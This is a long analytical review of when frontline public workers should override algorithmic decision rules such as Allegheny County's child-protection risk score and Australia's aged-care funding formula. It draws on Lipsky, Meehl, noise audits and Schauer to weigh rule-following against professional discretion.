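# When staff should override automated decision rules, and what rule-bound work does to their discretion

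## Rules, scores and discretion in frontline public work

Social workers, benefits officers, employment advisers and care assessors decide, case by case, what the state will do for or to people. Researchers call these frontline workers "street-level bureaucrats". Many of them now decide with a score, a formula or a detailed procedure on the screen, and any agency that introduces one has to settle whether staff may depart from it.

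A teacher might call the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, to report that a nine-year-old, an only child, keeps coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. The call screener has to decide whether to send an investigator to the home or dismiss the report, and for most reports state law leaves that choice to the county. The hotline unit makes more than 80 such decisions a day (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The screener checks the details with the caller and against official records, adds any other members of the household, and then runs a program that returns a number from 1 to 20.

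The number is a risk score, which ranks cases by the predicted chance of an outcome, in this case that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The developers worked from nearly 77,000 earlier reports and some 800 items of administrative data. Their first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the county dropped that part because a high score could then reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. A milder form of this problem remains. The county's web page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, in use since August 2016, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but a removal order records what officials did about a family and only indirectly what happened to the child.

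The screener and the supervisor have discretion, meaning they can choose between lawful courses of action in a case. The program and the county's policy on what follows from each score together form a decision rule, a fixed procedure that turns facts about a case into a recommendation or a decision. Suppose the nine-year-old's score is 5, so the software preselects dismissal. But the teacher has mentioned that a violent man moved in last week, and no record links him to the household. If the supervisor sends an investigator anyway, that is an override, a decision that differs from the rule's recommendation.

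### Checklists, formulas and risk scores

Decision rules in frontline services come in three main kinds. The oldest and most common are procedures and checklists, in which the worker gathers the facts and answers a fixed set of questions. About two thirds of US states use some version of a checklist tool called Structured Decision Making to assess risk to children. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists three drawbacks of the tool: the form has to be short enough to complete quickly, some items call for subjective answers, and workers make mistakes when filling it in. These complaints are plausible, although the county uses a rival tool and has an interest in defending it.

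Eligibility and funding formulas turn recorded facts into an entitlement, a penalty or a sum of money. In Support at Home, Australia's home care programme for older people, an assessor interviews the older person with a structured digital questionnaire. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes a "rules-based algorithm" that turns the answers into a funding level. The eight levels are worth from about 10,700 to about 78,100 Australian dollars a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

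Statistical risk scores, like the one in Allegheny County, are based on patterns in past cases. Most of their data comes from existing databases, so the worker enters little and may not know what information was used. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), whose results the county summarises, compared such a model with California's Structured Decision Making checklist. Of the 7% of children the model ranked as riskiest, 74.9% went into foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group ranked riskiest by the checklist. But the child protection system itself decides which children enter care, so the comparison is better evidence of which tool predicts those decisions than of which one detects danger.

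Such scores have spread unevenly. *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues, 2024) reports that 53 of 152 local authorities in England were using predictive tools in 2018. In the United States, Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties have introduced decision aids for child welfare. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a campaigning account hostile to such tools, reports that a $6 million federal programme invited state, territorial and tribal agencies to apply by July 2026 for money to pilot predictive analytics, including at hotline intake.

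The meaning of an override depends on the kind of rule. A supervisor who departs from a risk score predicts that the forecast is wrong for this family, and later events may show whether the supervisor was right. A fixed fine involves no forecast, so an official who waives it is making an exception to a policy that other people have had to bear, and has to justify the exception to them. Australia's funding formula has features of both, because it applies fixed criteria but critics judge it by how well it estimates the care a person needs.

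### Advisory, default and binding rules

How strongly a rule binds staff is separate from how it produces its answer. Staff may follow or ignore the output of an advisory rule. In Allegheny County, a score of 15 is advisory, so the screener and supervisor see it on the screen and decide how much weight to give it.

A default rule's output stands unless staff override it, usually with a recorded reason. When the score is between 18 and 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the Allegheny screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. When the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects dismissal, as it did for the nine-year-old. Supervisors may override either default and regularly do. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny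 Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that between December 2016 and November 2018, the tool's first years, staff agreed with 61% of the automatic recommendations to investigate.

Ohio's child welfare software requires workers to record a reason for each override. On the Ohio SACWIS *Policy Override (family assessment) screen*, a worker can see the calculated risk scores but cannot edit them. To move a family to the "intensive" level, the worker selects an override, ticks a reason and writes an explanation. State policy makes some of these overrides mandatory, so a recorded override does not always reflect the worker's discretion.

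The Australian aged care funding formula is a binding rule, meaning that staff have no power to change its result. Assessment delegates formally decide the funding level, but they must follow the criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe, according to an internal email released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026). The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the federal government, has called for the law to change so that assessors could override the algorithm's mistakes, as Orange City Life reported in *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

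The same statistical model can thus be advisory for one family and set the default for the next, because policy determines how binding its output is. Staff can also have more or less discretion in practice than the rules officially give them. In interviews by Kawakami and colleagues (2022), which the county summarises, some Allegheny screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it. An Australian assessor who cannot change the result still chooses how to record the answers that produce it.

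### Why frontline workers have discretion

The standard account of why frontline staff have discretion comes from *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, and argued that their daily decisions "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Legislators and senior officials set benefit levels and categories of eligibility, but people's circumstances vary more than those categories do, so frontline staff have to decide which category fits each person.

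Lipsky gave three reasons why discretion persists even where managers would like to remove it. First, many situations are too complicated for a fixed procedure; no police officer could carry instructions for every hostile encounter. Second, many tasks call for a response to the particular person. The public wants courts to treat like offences alike but also to consider an offender's circumstances, and it wants teachers to notice what an individual child could do. The third reason has less to do with good decisions. Discretion supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker, and Lipsky thought both effects helped to keep the welfare state legitimate.

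Scarcity shapes how workers use their discretion. They are trained to respond to individuals, but large caseloads and short hours force them to process people in batches, so they invent shortcuts. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, connects this part of Lipsky's account with Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which administrators consider the facts they can get in the time they have and settle for a good enough decision.

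Lipsky doubted that agencies could solve these problems by writing more rules. Welfare regulations were already so extensive and changed so often that staff could enforce only some of them, and having to choose which rules to invoke gave staff more discretion.

In one of Lipsky's cases, staff worked around a rule that managers had written specifically to remove discretion. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its estates, told staff to offer each applicant a place only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Applicants who refused all three went to the bottom of the list. Many employees disliked the plan and were particularly concerned for the elderly white tenants whom the authority had traditionally favoured. They stretched the provisions for exceptions and coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies. Files went missing,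 project managers failed to report vacancies, and the plan did not work.

Hospitals run by the Veterans Administration, the federal agency for former soldiers, could treat outpatients only if they were awaiting admission. Doctors got round this rule by putting patients on the pre-admission list who were never likely to be admitted, apparently so that they could treat them without wasting a bed. When the agency later allowed outpatient care, the pre-admission list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients transferred to the new programme.

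In these two cases, the same habits got sick veterans treated and helped keep Boston's housing segregated, so discretion is neither simply good nor simply bad. The cases also fit poorly with the definition of discretion as a choice between *lawful* courses, because losing an applicant's file is not lawful. Lipsky was interested in what workers can do in practice, which is often more than the law allows, and evidence about discretion has to distinguish what they can do from what they may lawfully do.

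### From the street to the system

Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people "to machines and programmed formats", but by 2002 some large Dutch government agencies had more or less done that (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002). *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* describes a movement through three forms of administration. In a street-level bureaucracy, caseworkers decide and computers at most store the data. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff handle cases through fixed electronic templates and decision trees, and much of the decision is already in the software. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides routine cases from beginning to end, and the remaining staff build the system, manage it, answer questions or deal with objections.

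Student grants are the main example. Officials once estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Each automated step required the agency to standardise the step before it. A template for decision letters, for example, needs defined categories of decision, which in turn need standard information. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officials. From about 1996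 the agency began to do without the form processors too, as students entered their own data.

The same change happened faster with speeding fines. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Afterwards, a camera recorded the number plate, a central agency sent out a fixed fine, and a missing sign no longer reduced it.

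Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion had not disappeared but had passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who decide what a vague term in a statute will mean in code and which databases to connect. In the student grants system, designers translated the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their version. It had applied to everyone, whereas a caseworker's misreading would have affected only that caseworker's students. Bovens and Zouridis also warn that rigidity creates a new arbitrariness, and they propose hardship clauses and a guarantee that a member of staff will assess an individual's situation on request. A footnote cites Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that most errors occurred where software gave incomplete support, because civil servants then relied on it too heavily. If this is true more generally,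 having a person work with a partial system could be worse than either full automation or leaving the work to people.

All this is a hypothesis, though later writers often treat it as a finding. Dedyaev (2026), for example, says in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that Bovens and Zouridis showed that computerisation shifts discretion to system architects. Bovens and Zouridis drew their evidence from two Dutch agencies and confined their argument to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework. They left open whether the same would happen in teaching, nursing or policing, and expected the change to come more easily where the law has an if-then form and the organisation is large and centralised. The title of Evans and Harris's *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion* indicates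 that the loss of discretion is disputed, at least for social work.

The hypothesis also has two parts that need separate tests: that caseworkers lose discretion and that system designers gain it. Caseworkers might lose discretion without designers gaining any, if the programmers only copy out a very detailed statute. Or designers might gain considerable power while caseworkers keep theirs, because caseworkers still decide what to enter. A child protection hotline is a hard case for the thesis because its screeners make a large volume of decisions, but no if-then law specifies when a hungry child warrants a visit.

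### Two questions and four positions

Whether staff should be able to override a rule depends partly on value judgments about how much weight equal treatment deserves against attention to the individual, and about who should answer for a mistake. It also depends partly on evidence, because a power to override is easier to defend if the staff who use it improve on the rule's decisions more often than they make them worse.

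How rules affect staff judgement is an empirical question. Snow distinguishes workers who ignore a tool, defer to it, or combine it with their own judgement, and only observation can establish where each of these happens. In the discussions Wildeman (2026) analysed in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and were unlikely to change a decision to fit the number. Such evidence also matters when deciding whether staff should be able to override a rule, because a right to override protects nobody if the staff who hold it always defer.

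There are four main positions on these questions. Some people would hold staff to the rule, because algorithms tend to outperform humans at forecasting and because a rule treats like cases alike. Others would give professionals the last word, because someone who has met the family knows things that no database contains. All thirteen social work professionals whom Wassall and colleagues interviewed in Britain were averse to algorithmic decision systems. A third group would allow overrides only in defined circumstances and with reasons that somebody later checks. A fourth would stop treating the individual override as the safeguard. Green (2022), whose survey of forty-one oversight policies Dedyaev summarises, found that human reviewers often fail to provide meaningful control and may lend legitimacy to a system they cannot correct.

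## The case for holding staff to the rule

People who would hold staff to the rule rely on four premises: simple rules predict at least as well as experts, experts disagree about the same case, the state should treat like cases alike, and staff who can freely override the rule will bring back the error and variation it removed. How much each premise matters depends on the rule. Evidence about prediction bears directly on a risk score, while the case for making a benefits formula binding depends mostly on equal treatment.

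### Formulas against experts

The earliest comparison drew on a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 people paroled in Illinois. Burgess listed 21 factors, including age and type of offence, and counted how many were in each parolee's favour. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions. According to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), they were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but markedly worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

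In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of a formula. The experts did better in only one, and a later correction turned that result into a tie. In what Meehl called clinical prediction, a person combines the facts by judgment, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In statistical or "mechanical" prediction, a fixed procedure combines them. Either method can use any kind of fact, including a professional's impressions. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, the formula's 30 items included psychiatrists' own ratings of their patients' characters. The formula correctly predicted 90% of the remissions, and the psychiatric staff predicted 52%.

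Frontline workers often say they need to meet a person to judge the case well. Theodore Sarbin tested something close to this in 1943, when he compared college counsellors' predictions of students' grades with those of an equation based on an aptitude test and the students' high school records. The counsellors also had several other tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as accurately as the equation did, and men's grades less accurately.

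Meehl restated the case in the journal *Science* in 1989 with two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust. The fullest count is a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, which Grove and Meehl summarised in 1996 and which was published in full in 2000. It covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with experts who included social workers and parole board members. Grove's team counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly level in 64. The experts never had less information than the formula and in most studies had more. Their training and experience made little difference, and the eight studies in which they did better had no field or profession in common. Recht also cites a 2006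 meta-analysis of 48 predictions, in which statistical methods were more accurate for 52%, clinicians were more accurate for 10%, and the two were comparable for the rest.

These results support the claim that formulas do at least as well as human judgment more strongly than the claim that they do better, because nearly half of Grove's studies found the two about equal. In those cases, Grove and Meehl would use the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The saving is smaller where a worker has to talk to the family anyway.

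In *The use of algorithms in society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues on bail decisions. The strictest judges in their data jailed many defendants who were not especially risky. Had those judges jailed the same number but chosen the riskiest, the reduction in crime would have been 75.8% larger. Or they could have kept the existing reduction while jailing fewer than half as many people. These figures depend on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe.

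### Why crude rules do well

Burgess's count treated every factor equally, though some matter more than others, and still did about as well as psychiatrists. The main reason is that a formula gives the same facts the same weight every time. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg measured the benefit of this consistency in 1970. He took 29 clinicians' judgements, made from personality test profiles, about whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that reproduced how that person tended to weigh the test scores. When he compared both with the patients' psychiatric diagnoses, every equation did better than the clinician it imitated, because the clinicians weighed the scores in a reasonable way but did so inconsistently. The gain was small, but researchers found it again in 15 studies of other tasks.

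Even the choice of weights matters less than one would expect. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reported in 1974 that randomly chosen weights did as well as weights copied from experts, as long as each factor counted in the right direction.

Recht gives a mathematical reason why experts find the formula so hard to beat. Among people with identical records, a share *q* will go on to have the outcome. Each person receives the same forecast *p*, between 0 and 1, and the penalty is its squared distance from what happens (1 if the outcome occurs, 0 if it does not). The average penalty for the group is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The best forecast for everyone in the group is therefore the group's rate, which a statistical rule estimates from past cases.

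Suppose that 100 children have identical records and that 20 of them later come to harm. A rule that assigns every child a 20% risk has an average penalty of 0.16. If workers instead rate half the children at 10% and half at 30%, without knowing anything that distinguishes them, the average penalty rises to 0.17. The workers' forecasts still average 20%, so they are unbiased overall, and the extra error comes entirely from the workers' disagreement.

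The proof does not apply to a worker who knows something outside the record. A worker who can tell which 20 children are in danger will easily beat the rule. So the experimental results matter more here than the mathematics, and in most of Grove's studies the experts had extra information and still did not beat the rule.

### Noise and how to measure it

The variation between those two workers is noise, meaning unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and Sunstein, describes the general problem. Harvard Kennedy School's short description of the book, also titled *Noise*, lists child protection among the fields it covers. The book divides noise into three types, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* illustrates. Level noise is a difference in average severity, as when one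 judge gives longer sentences than another for the same series of bank robberies. Pattern noise is disagreement about particular cases, which can arise even between people who are equally strict overall. Occasion noise is one person's inconsistency, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

A noise audit measures this variation directly. An agency gives several staff the same case files, asks them to judge each one independently and looks at how much their judgments differ. The agency does not need to know the right answers, which is a considerable advantage in child protection, where it may never learn the truth about a family.

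*Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making* (Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo, 2025) reports such an audit with 49 Norwegian child welfare workers. The researchers wrote ten fictional cases with the help of three heads of agency. The cases ranged from a detailed account of suspected violence to a brief referral from a kindergarten. Each worker rated the care in each case from 1 (severe neglect) to 9 (normal care). The workers' agreement was 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For some cases, the ratings looked almost random.

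The researchers then calculated each worker's average rating across the ten cases and compared the spread of those averages with the total variation. Level noise, which comes from some workers being generally stricter than others, made up 24.7% of the total. The rest was pattern and occasion noise, which the researchers couldn't separate because each worker rated each case only once. Nordmo and colleagues also cite a Spanish study in which professionals read the same case description, and 62% favored keeping the family together while 38% favored separating it.

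Such audits probably overstate the noise in final decisions, because the workers in the audit each judged a short description alone, whereas Norwegian agencies make major decisions in teams with the whole file.

The audit also gives defenders of rules some reason for caution. Six months later, 44 workers rated the same cases again, this time scoring concerns such as alcohol misuse and risk of violence separately, and the researchers averaged the scores. Agreement rose only to 0.54, a change small enough to be chance. Dividing a judgement into separate scores may therefore do little for consistency if each score takes as much judgement. Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm* that algorithms in public agencies remove noise altogether, which is true only once the facts have been entered. If two assessors record the same older person's needs differently, the formula will produce two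 different budgets.

### Equal treatment and fixed budgets

Noise is a source of error, but many people would object to it even if it did not reduce accuracy. A family that is investigated because of who answered the telephone has grounds for complaint, even if either decision would have been defensible. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) base this objection on the rule of law, arguing that a result that depends on the assigned official's leanings undermines a basic notion of legality. The Australian government has defended its binding aged care rules with a version of this argument, that a formula makes assessments consistent.

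A formula treats two people alike if their recorded answers match, but they may differ in something the form leaves out, so equal treatment alone doesn't show that the rule treats the right people equally. Defenders of the rule can accept this and still oppose individual overrides. They can argue that if the missing fact matters, the agency should add it to the rule, so that everyone in that position benefits, not only those whose worker noticed it and was willing to act on it.

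When the budget is fixed, making an exception for one family also takes help away from another. Suppose a county's investigators can visit 40 families a week and the rule has picked the 40 with the highest scores. If a supervisor adds a family from further down the list, one of those 40 has to wait. The supervisor knows a good deal about the added family but may never learn which one was displaced. In Lipsky's Boston housing case, the places that staff steered to favoured applicants would otherwise have gone to other people on the list.

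Haim and Vaithianathan report that child protection agencies in the United States investigate around half of the referrals they receive, and argue that they should concentrate their limited resources on cases with a real potential for danger. This is a strong reason for supervisors to consider which family an exception would displace, but a weaker reason to forbid exceptions, because the family they add may be in more danger. A defender of the rule still has to show that the list ranks families better than supervisors do. The argument also has less force for an uncapped benefit, where taxpayers bear the cost of a concession and no other claimant loses a place.

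### Broken legs

Meehl supplied the best-known exception to this argument. A sociologist has an equation that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday night, but then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to keep trusting the equation. A broken-leg case is one with a rare, decisive fact that the rule leaves out. Each such fact may be very unusual, but there are many different ones, so Grove and Meehl accept that together they could affect a sizeable number of people.

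Grove and Meehl also think that professionals see exceptions to the formula ("broken legs") far too often. When the expert and the formula agree, they have the same success rate, so any difference in overall accuracy comes from the cases where the expert departs from the formula. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall, and in the studies they do not. Grove and Meehl conclude that the departures tend to be mistakes. Strictly, this follows only for the studies in which the formula was more accurate. Where the two were equally accurate, the departures did about as much good as harm.

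Professionals can easily miss this in their own work, because they remember the case where they would have corrected the formula's mistake and forget the ones where they would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

The cinema example is also much clearer than most real cases. Anyone can see a hip cast, and everyone agrees that it will keep a person at home. Social workers seldom have a fact or a consequence that certain. In the case of the nine-year-old in Allegheny County, the teacher who mentioned a violent man moving in may be wrong about him, and even if the teacher is right, nobody knows how likely the man is to hurt this child. The report is relevant and may well justify a visit, but it is less conclusive than a broken leg. Confirmation that the child has moved to another household would be closer.

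Grove and Meehl find a gap in their own argument. Experts sometimes depart from a formula because they have noticed something special about a case, and sometimes because they have weighed the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. The first kind of departure might usually be right, but the studies would not show it if the second kind were much more common. In that case, telling experts to ignore special facts would make their decisions worse. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this, though researchers have since examined overrides in working agencies. Grove and Meehl advised teaching professionals that the formula generally does better, and letting them depart from it only when the evidence is very clear.

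Even the founders of this position would not bind staff to a forecast in every case. They objected to letting workers override it on confidence alone. Meehl, whose 1954 book ends with the prediction that "always the actuary will have the final word", proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they say "this one is different", and ignoring such claims if they do worse than the actuarial table.

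### How well the argument transfers to frontline work

Many of the studies behind the first premise concern diagnosis, prognosis or success in training, where a later event shows who was right. Frontline decisions often have no such test. Whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, for example, depends on fairness as well as fact, and no later event will settle it. Recht points out that Meehl's result covers only questions with a few possible answers and machine-readable data, and that Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Grove and Meehl argue, however, that the studies already range from cancer recovery to football results, so anyone who thinks their own field is different should name it and run the comparison. They add that choosing any intervention involves a prediction, because people choose interventions they hope will help.

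This is a good reply for the decision to investigate a family, which depends on what will happen otherwise. British studies by Wilkins and Meindl, summarised by Nordmo and colleagues, found that child welfare workers' forecasts of future events in a case were on average close to chance. This makes it hard to assume that the workers would predict better than a given score, though it does not prove that the score would do better. The reply does not help with the claimant and the missed appointment. Anyone defending a binding rule there has to rely on equal treatment.

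A rule may also predict the wrong thing. The county in the western United States that Haim and Vaithianathan studied uses a risk score that leaves out what the caller has just reported. State law requires staff to assess whether there has been harm to the child or a substantial risk of imminent harm, so staff who had to follow the score would be ignoring the allegation they are required to assess. The county uses the score only to support their decisions. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* describes another mismatch in WARM, a child welfare risk assessment that turned out to measure how parents responded to a caseworker's intervention. Its ratings often diverged from the risks that caseworkers described in their own notes.

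Sunstein concedes that discrimination can affect what an algorithm is built to predict, but thinks that a properly constructed one holds a great deal of promise. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) say that officials should judge each use separately and ask whether the algorithm works better than the existing human procedure, since neither will be perfect. On this view, predicting the wrong thing is a reason for the agency to change the rule, as Allegheny County did when it stopped predicting repeat reports. But that takes time, and until the rule changes, staff who are bound by it cannot help a family even when they can see that the decision is wrong.

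Consistency is also worth little when a rule makes the same mistake every time. In the example of the 100 children, disagreement between workers added 0.01 to the average penalty. A rule that gave every child a 35% risk, when the true rate was 20%, would have no noise but would add 0.0225, more than twice as much. Defenders of rules can answer that a uniform mistake is easier to find and correct, as the Dutch court ruling on student travel expenses suggests. But this is true only if somebody looks for the mistake or an affected person has the means to go to court.

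Some rules become wrong because the world changes. Grove and Meehl thought this was obvious, though the size of the effect was unknown. They recommended periodic checks, and noted that a clinician's experience goes out of date too. Recht cites newer evidence that prediction rules often lose accuracy quickly, and that medical risk assessments may stay unchanged for decades although they become ineffective within years. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, the Structured Decision Making checklist uses the same weights in many states and counties, typically without local validation. Grove and Meehl thought that a trainee or a clerk could check a borrowed formula by counting its correct and incorrect predictions for a couple of years. An agency that binds its staff to a formula without even this check cannot rely on the 136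 studies for support, because they show that formulas generally predict well, not that this one still does.

A remaining objection is that statistics describe groups, while a client is one person. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine a patient who wants to know how often an operation succeeds, and a doctor who replies that the patient is unique and percentages are irrelevant. No sensible patient would accept that answer. Recht agrees that averages are informative but objects to letting them settle everything. He argues that once everyone has agreed to judge decisions by their average success, a statistical rule wins almost by definition, and benefits that the chosen measure leaves out are ignored. An agency with thousands of cases has good reason to care about its average. But a patient who wants to know the odds before an operation will also want the surgeon to be free to stop if that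 morning's scan shows something new.

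## The case for giving professional judgement the last word

A surgeon can stop because of something on that morning's scan, and many social workers want the same kind of authority over a score or a formula. If they had it, every rule in frontline work would be advisory, and a qualified person who had dealt with the client would decide, without first having to show that the case was exceptional. Most of the arguments for this do not depend on social workers forecasting better than a formula, which the studies that Grove and Meehl collected suggest they generally do not.

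### Where general rules misfire

In the chapter *Of equity* in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that laws fail in some cases because they are general. A legislator has to use general terms even where no general statement is correct, and so lays down what holds in most cases, knowing that it will not hold in all. Aristotle faulted neither the law nor the legislator for this, because human affairs vary too much. He thought it right to correct the law in exceptional cases, as the legislator would have done if present. He called this equity, and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to follow the outline of each stone.

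The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer set out a modern account of rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) and summarised it in an article, *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). A rule has a justification. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for instance, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases its justification does not, such as a careful fifteen-year-old, and under-inclusive when it misses cases its justification covers, such as a reckless adult. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule has both faults, since it excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, admits a bear.

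The same score can give one person too much help and another too little. Suppose a council funds home care by adding up points for the daily tasks a person cannot manage alone, and two women in their eighties each score 12, which brings ten hours of help a week. The first has arthritis and needs help washing and dressing in the morning and cooking in the evening, for which seven hours would be enough. The second has early dementia. She can physically do these tasks but forgets to, or starts cooking and leaves the gas on, so the assessor ticks the same boxes. She needs someone to look in several times a day, which would take about sixteen hours. If the formula is meant to match help to need, it gives the first woman three hours too many and the second six too few, even though the assessor recorded both cases correctly.

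The council should add dementia to the form, but the next two people with equal scores will differ in something else. Schauer points out that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can misfire in circumstances that nobody imagined when writing it. Where the rule is a statistical model, a longer form makes each prediction more individual but may also leave it resting on less evidence. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, illustrate this with a medical model that compares each patient with similar past patients. The more facts the model uses, the fewer past patients match on all of them.

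Schauer himself did not side with the professionals. He thought that following a rule means following it even in some cases where it gives the wrong answer, and that this can be worth doing. DeCew (1994) explains in her review of *Playing By the Rules* that his defence depends on which errors one fears more. Someone who worries about bias, ignorance or confusion in the people deciding will accept the rule's known mistakes in order to avoid theirs. The two women's cases show that the formula makes mistakes, but not that assessors free to use their own judgement would make fewer.

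Aristotle's version also requires the official to do what the legislator would have wanted, a condition that many overrides would fail. The Boston housing staff who coached favoured applicants were defeating the purpose of the integration plan, so they cannot claim equity as a defence. The Veterans Administration doctors have a better claim, since the agency later changed its rule to allow what they had been doing.

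Schauer also notes that letting in the guide dog seems a smaller assertion of power than extending the rule to keep out bears. With a care budget, neither correction is small, because giving the second woman six more hours spends money that nobody allotted to her, and cutting the first woman's hours takes away care she was due under the formula. Social workers who ask for the last word presumably want to add hours, but the same authority would also let them cut hours.

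### A decision on one's own case

A person might object that even an accurate score describes other people. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, the computer scientist Reuben Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. He separates this idea from consistency and non-discrimination, since a rule could satisfy both and still leave out what is particular to the person. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects that predictive algorithms in court draw their authority from facts about populations, whereas the law has traditionally evaluated the individual.

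An earlier chapter, Binns's *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession* (2018), reports the objection from a member of the public. A participant in an experiment on automated decisions considered a man whom a model had refused a loan because of how earlier borrowers behaved, and protested, "He isn't the same person." Binns thinks this protest has some merit, because even if everyone else with the same recorded features had defaulted, the next person might not.

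The obvious reply is that human judgement also relies on generalising from past cases. A social worker who worries about a violent man moving in with a child does so because such men have hurt children before. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, offer some quantitative support for this reply. They studied 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, on whether to release defendants on a personal bond, which requires no cash bail. For each magistrate, they looked for a short decision tree, at most five questions deep, to reproduce the decisions from facts such as age and previous warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of their decisions.

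That figure overstates the trees' accuracy, because the researchers had first set aside the cases, about 18% of the total, that none of their good models could predict. For a magistrate with an average share of such cases, 85% of the remaining cases is about 70% of all cases. Still, much of what looked like individual consideration followed a simple pattern, which differed from one magistrate to the next. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. A defendant who wanted his case considered individually might well have received a decision based on a magistrate's private rule about young men.

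Cen and Raghavan concede that people rely on averages too, but argue for treating data-driven rules differently, partly because of their scale. If a popular hiring algorithm undervalues an applicant, every employer who uses it will turn that applicant down, whereas human employers make different mistakes and one of them may say yes. On this view, the variation that *Noise* condemns also gives people a second chance. The argument is weaker in public services, because a family in Allegheny County cannot take its case to another county's hotline.

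Supporters of professional judgement have another, better reason, which is that a person can consider facts nobody planned for when fixing the model's inputs. A judge who learns during a hearing that the defendant has dependants can reconsider, but a model with no field for dependants will return the same number as before.

Binns's 2018 chapter deals with a related objection, that designers could catch the exceptions by adding more data. He replies that the necessary data may never exist. If the authorities never release prisoners rated "high risk", nobody knows how those prisoners would have behaved. This is a good reply, but a human reviewer has no experience of such releases either. The professional is left with a narrower claim than Binns's definition suggests, which is that people also generalise but can be persuaded by a reason why the generalisation fails in a particular case.

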